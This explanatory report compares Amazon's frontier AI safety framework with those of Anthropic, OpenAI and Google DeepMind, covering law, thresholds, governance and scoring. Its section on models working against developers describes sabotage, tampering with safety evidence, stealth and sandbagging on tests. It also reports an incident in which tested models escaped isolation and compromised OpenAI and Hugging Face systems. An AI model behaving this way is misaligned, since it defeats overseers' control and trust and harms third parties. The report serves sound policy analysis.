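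California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version within 30 days and explain why it made the change. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

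Breaking a promise in the framework can be an offence under SB 53, though under the Seoul commitments it would only embarrass the company. But the company still writes the promises, so a developer that sets very high thresholds can comply fully while releasing models that its competitors would hold back.

The law applies to a developer if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, and has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Amazon easily passes the revenue test. The computing test is less certain, and a rough calculation for Ergo shows why. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text, that the model processes. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, but KIberblick reports that only 55 billion of them are active for any one token. At that rate, Ergo would reach 10²⁶ operations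 after about 300 trillion tokens:

6 × (55 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁶

Developers of large open-weight models in 2024 and 2025 typically reported training on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Ergo's initial training was therefore probably well below the threshold, although later rounds of training also count and could add a good deal. Another Amazon model, even an unreleased one, could also bring the company under the law.

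If California's SB 53 applies to Amazon, the February 2025 text would probably not satisfy it. The law requires a framework to cover the risks of using models inside the company, which Amazon's does not clearly do. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. Amazon could meet these requirements by revising the Framework or publishing a separate document for California.

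The EU's AI Act covers smaller models, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the same arithmetic, Ergo would exceed that threshold if it were trained on about 30 trillion tokens, well within the usual range. Amazon licenses the model to European users through a subsidiary in Luxembourg, and releasing the weights openly does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act's safety duties.

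Amazon has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Like the Framework, the Code covers weapons and cyberattacks, but it also covers the loss of human control over AI and the harmful manipulation of people, for which Amazon has no thresholds. The Code also requires signatories to state which kinds of attacker their security should withstand, which Amazon did not do in Appendix A. Under the Code, a company's duty to protect a model's weights ends once it makes them available for download.

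The Code may give the public less information than it gives regulators. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model, but they need to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore receive a full safety report on Ergo that people who download the model never see.

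## How the Framework compares with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Three competitors had already published similar policies when Amazon wrote the Framework. Anthropic (2023) published the first, a Responsible Scaling Policy aimed at catastrophes such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published its policy in May 2024 and version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, according to the version list in *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 2.0 came out three days before the earlier of the two dates in Amazon's file name.

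All four companies follow the same pattern of thresholds, tests and safeguards, and some of their terms are similar, such as Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds". These similarities don't establish that Amazon copied anyone. Amazon cites the Seoul commitments and a Frontier Model Forum paper on testing, but credits no competitor. By contrast, two months after Amazon's framework appeared, OpenAI acknowledged in footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing risks.

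In its December 2025 survey, METR identified nine common elements in frontier AI safety policies, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and a process for updates. Six companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had all nine. Amazon's had eight, lacking only conditions for halting development. This count makes the policies look more alike than they are, because METR recorded only whether each element was present, not how demanding it was.

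### The current texts

Amazon's text is now the oldest of the four, and Amazon does not appear to have revised it. Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) seven times since February 2025, and the latest version is 3.4. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1. OpenAI still uses version 2 of its Preparedness Framework but announced in August 2026 that it would change it.

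The table below compares the four frameworks. In it, a "misaligned" model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The security levels come from RAND, a research institute, and rank protections for model weights by how capable an attacker they should withstand.

| | Amazon | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current text | February 2025, no version number | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
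| Risk areas | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Levels in each area | One | Two for weapons, one for each other area | Two, High and Critical | One critical level for each kind of misuse and two for AI research, plus lower "tracked" levels for CBRN and misalignment |
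| Models that deceive or escape control | No threshold | Threshold for AI that could plausibly carry out sabotage | Research categories, with some duties attached | Tracked level for stealth |
| Named security levels | None | Present protections (ASL-3); RAND level 4 only as advice to the industry | High; Critical left unspecified | Levels 2+, 3 and 4, aligned with RAND's |
| What stops without safeguards | Deployment | Development and deployment, in certain competitive situations | Deployment at High, development at Critical | Deployment; also development if security is inadequate |
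| Who decides | Senior leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a safety group | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Who can challenge | Nobody named | Board, trust, and staff through anonymous reports | Board committee | Nobody named |
| Outside review | Outside testers, but no required review | Required for some risk reports | Outside experts advise | Outside experts "as needed" |
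| Main change since February 2025 | None published | Separated its own plans from advice to the industry | Added research categories and dropped manipulation | Added manipulation and tracked levels |

Anthropic and OpenAI now cover legal compliance in documents separate from their safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law, while calling the Preparedness Framework its foundation.

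### Where each company sets its thresholds

Amazon's three risk areas are the three that METR found most often across the industry. Amazon covers more types of weapons than OpenAI, which leaves nuclear and radiological weapons in a research category, and Anthropic, whose current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. Anthropic also has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at them.

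Amazon's Framework does not mention manipulation, but this is hard to call an oversight because the companies disagree about the risk. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). That September, Google DeepMind added a level, which it calls exploratory, for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

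The single threshold in each area is a practical drawback of Amazon's Framework. The Framework required no response to the radiological uplift from Nova 2.0 Lite, because Amazon had judged the model to be below the CBRN threshold. Google DeepMind has a lower "tracked" level for CBRN, which covers uplift that creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". A model that reaches this level needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk before external release, though Nova 2.0 Lite might not have reached it either.

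Amazon's baseline for uplift may rise as other companies release models, whereas its competitors mostly use fixed baselines. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons.

However, when Google DeepMind later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. This rule lets a company lower its precautions whenever a competitor does.

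The largest differences are in automated AI research. Amazon's threshold requires full automation, but the other three companies have thresholds that a model can reach while people are still doing some of the research:

- OpenAI's High level applies when a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.
- Google DeepMind's lower critical level applies when the use of AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate.
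- Anthropic's threshold applies either when its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or when AI research plausibly doubles the rate of progress.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic narrowed this test in July 2026. The threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much.

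Even with that change, Amazon's threshold would probably be the last of the four to trigger.

### Models that work against their developers

Amazon has no threshold for a model that deceives its developers or resists their control, though each of the other three companies addresses this somewhere.

Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that later has catastrophic effects. Anthropic expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of its successors or tamper with the evidence about their safety. Google DeepMind's tracked level applies once a model is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company then periodically assesses the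 risk, including from its own use of the model.

OpenAI's research categories include "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use. This matters for Amazon even if misuse is its only concern, because a model that underperforms in testing could pass a maximal capability evaluation. OpenAI's policy is to use test methods that overcome sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability. Amazon has no equivalent rule. However, METR considered whether Amazon had badly underestimated Nova 2.0 Lite when it reviewed the model, so Amazon's practice may be better than the Framework's text on this point.

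An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 illustrates the problem. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards to see everything they could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that nobody had told them to attack.

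Amazon's promise not to deploy would not have helped, because there was no deployment and no malicious user. The harm came from the kind of test that the Framework requires. Amazon runs its computing clusters in isolated networks, which should help contain a model, but OpenAI also had isolation controls.

### Stopping deployment and stopping development

OpenAI has the clearest rule about stopping development. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Google DeepMind requires adequate security before it develops such a model further, but other safeguards can generally wait until deployment. Google DeepMind may also accept less than the recommended level of security if that matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the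 risks.

A real case has since arisen under OpenAI's rule. On 7 August 2026 the company determined that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on 1 September. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold.

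OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The halt was only partial, because some Astra training continued in environments that met new security requirements, which OpenAI had defined only in the preceding weeks. Whether this satisfies the commitment to "halt further development" depends on whether those requirements amount to the Critical standard that the 2025 text did not define. Amazon would face a similar problem, since it has not specified the stronger security it plans for models at its thresholds.

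Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this unconditional rule in February 2026. Anthropic now promises certain measures of its own and sets out stricter ones for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

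Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its automated research threshold. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors. The second is when all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic needs to catch up. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

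On paper, Amazon's promise not to deploy is firmer than Anthropic's in one respect, because Amazon makes no exception for what competitors do. This comparison makes Amazon look slightly better than it should. Its definition of uplift may already take competitors' models into account, and according to its own published evaluations, none of its models has reached a threshold, so the promise has not yet stopped it from deploying one.

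### Who decides, and who can object

Anthropic describes its decision process in the most detail. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a risk report every three to six months. They share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that competitors' models pose anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report too. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

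Anthropic must get outside review of a report only when it covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and it approves the choice of reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers may publish their disagreements. Amazon pays outsiders to test its models, but the Framework gives them no right to see the full argument for releasing a model or to publish an objection.

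At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Google DeepMind is vaguer than Amazon. It refers to an "appropriate governance function" without identifying it, while Amazon at least names the executives who receive a report. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges that version an improvement overall but calls its governance section thin.

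### How SaferAI scored the four

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has tried to quantify such differences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Amazon scored 18 percent, the median. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Google DeepMind scored 20.

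| | Amazon | Median | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 11% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 16% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 23% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 22% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 51% |

Amazon could nearly triple its score, to 51 percent, by adopting the best practices already found among its peers (last column).

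Judging from its text, Amazon probably lost points for lacking a process to discover risks that nobody has listed yet, which Stelling and colleagues looked for. It promises only to work with governments and experts on threats that may be new. Stelling and colleagues also wanted companies to state how much risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Amazon writes of "severe" risk and "appropriate" safeguards, whereas OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amazon also has no dedicated risk officer, but this hardly sets it apart from other companies, since only Anthropic documents a similar position. Naming the executives who must review a dangerous result probably helped Amazon on governance, where Google DeepMind scored 11 percent.

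The scores are based on what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company could score well on promises it never kept. Amazon would get credit for promising uplift studies, but its study with nearly 800 participants would not raise its score further. The criteria also focus more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is, and scoring them takes judgement. SaferAI has a possible conflict of interest because it helped write one of the twelve frameworks.

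Some of the scores are also out of date. The study appeared in December 2025 and SaferAI revised it in March 2026, before Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework. Anthropic's score is most likely for version 2.2 of its policy, which was in force when the study came out. Anthropic might now score lower on conditions for pausing and higher on outside review. Amazon's score still applies to its current text.

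### The argument over pace in late 2026

By late 2026 the companies were also arguing about whether the whole industry should slow down. OpenAI supported "pacing the frontier" through joint action by laboratories and government measures. On 30 November its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

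The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy permits a delay like this but requires one only in the competitive situations described above.

Amazon has not joined them. In September it called for rigorous testing and safeguards, as Reuters reported, but it did not back a slowdown. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, went further in a blog post on 23 November. Moore (2026), in *Get the foundation right*, reports his view that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and that companies should be bold in deploying AI. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*, quotes the post's central idea that trust comes from engineering systems whose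 outcomes stay under control "regardless of what's running inside them", not from promises about intentions.

Much of Garman's argument is sound, because a promise to stop depends on the company's willingness to keep it, while a well-built barrier works whatever anyone's intentions. But it is an odd position for Amazon, whose own safety policy consists largely of promises, including one to hold back a model. Building barriers and pausing development are also less separate than Garman suggests. After its models got through the barriers it had built, OpenAI paused some of its training so that its engineers could build better ones.

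Garman's approach also depends on controlling the system in which a model runs. AWS can control that system for models on its own cloud, but not for a copy of Ergo on someone else's machines.
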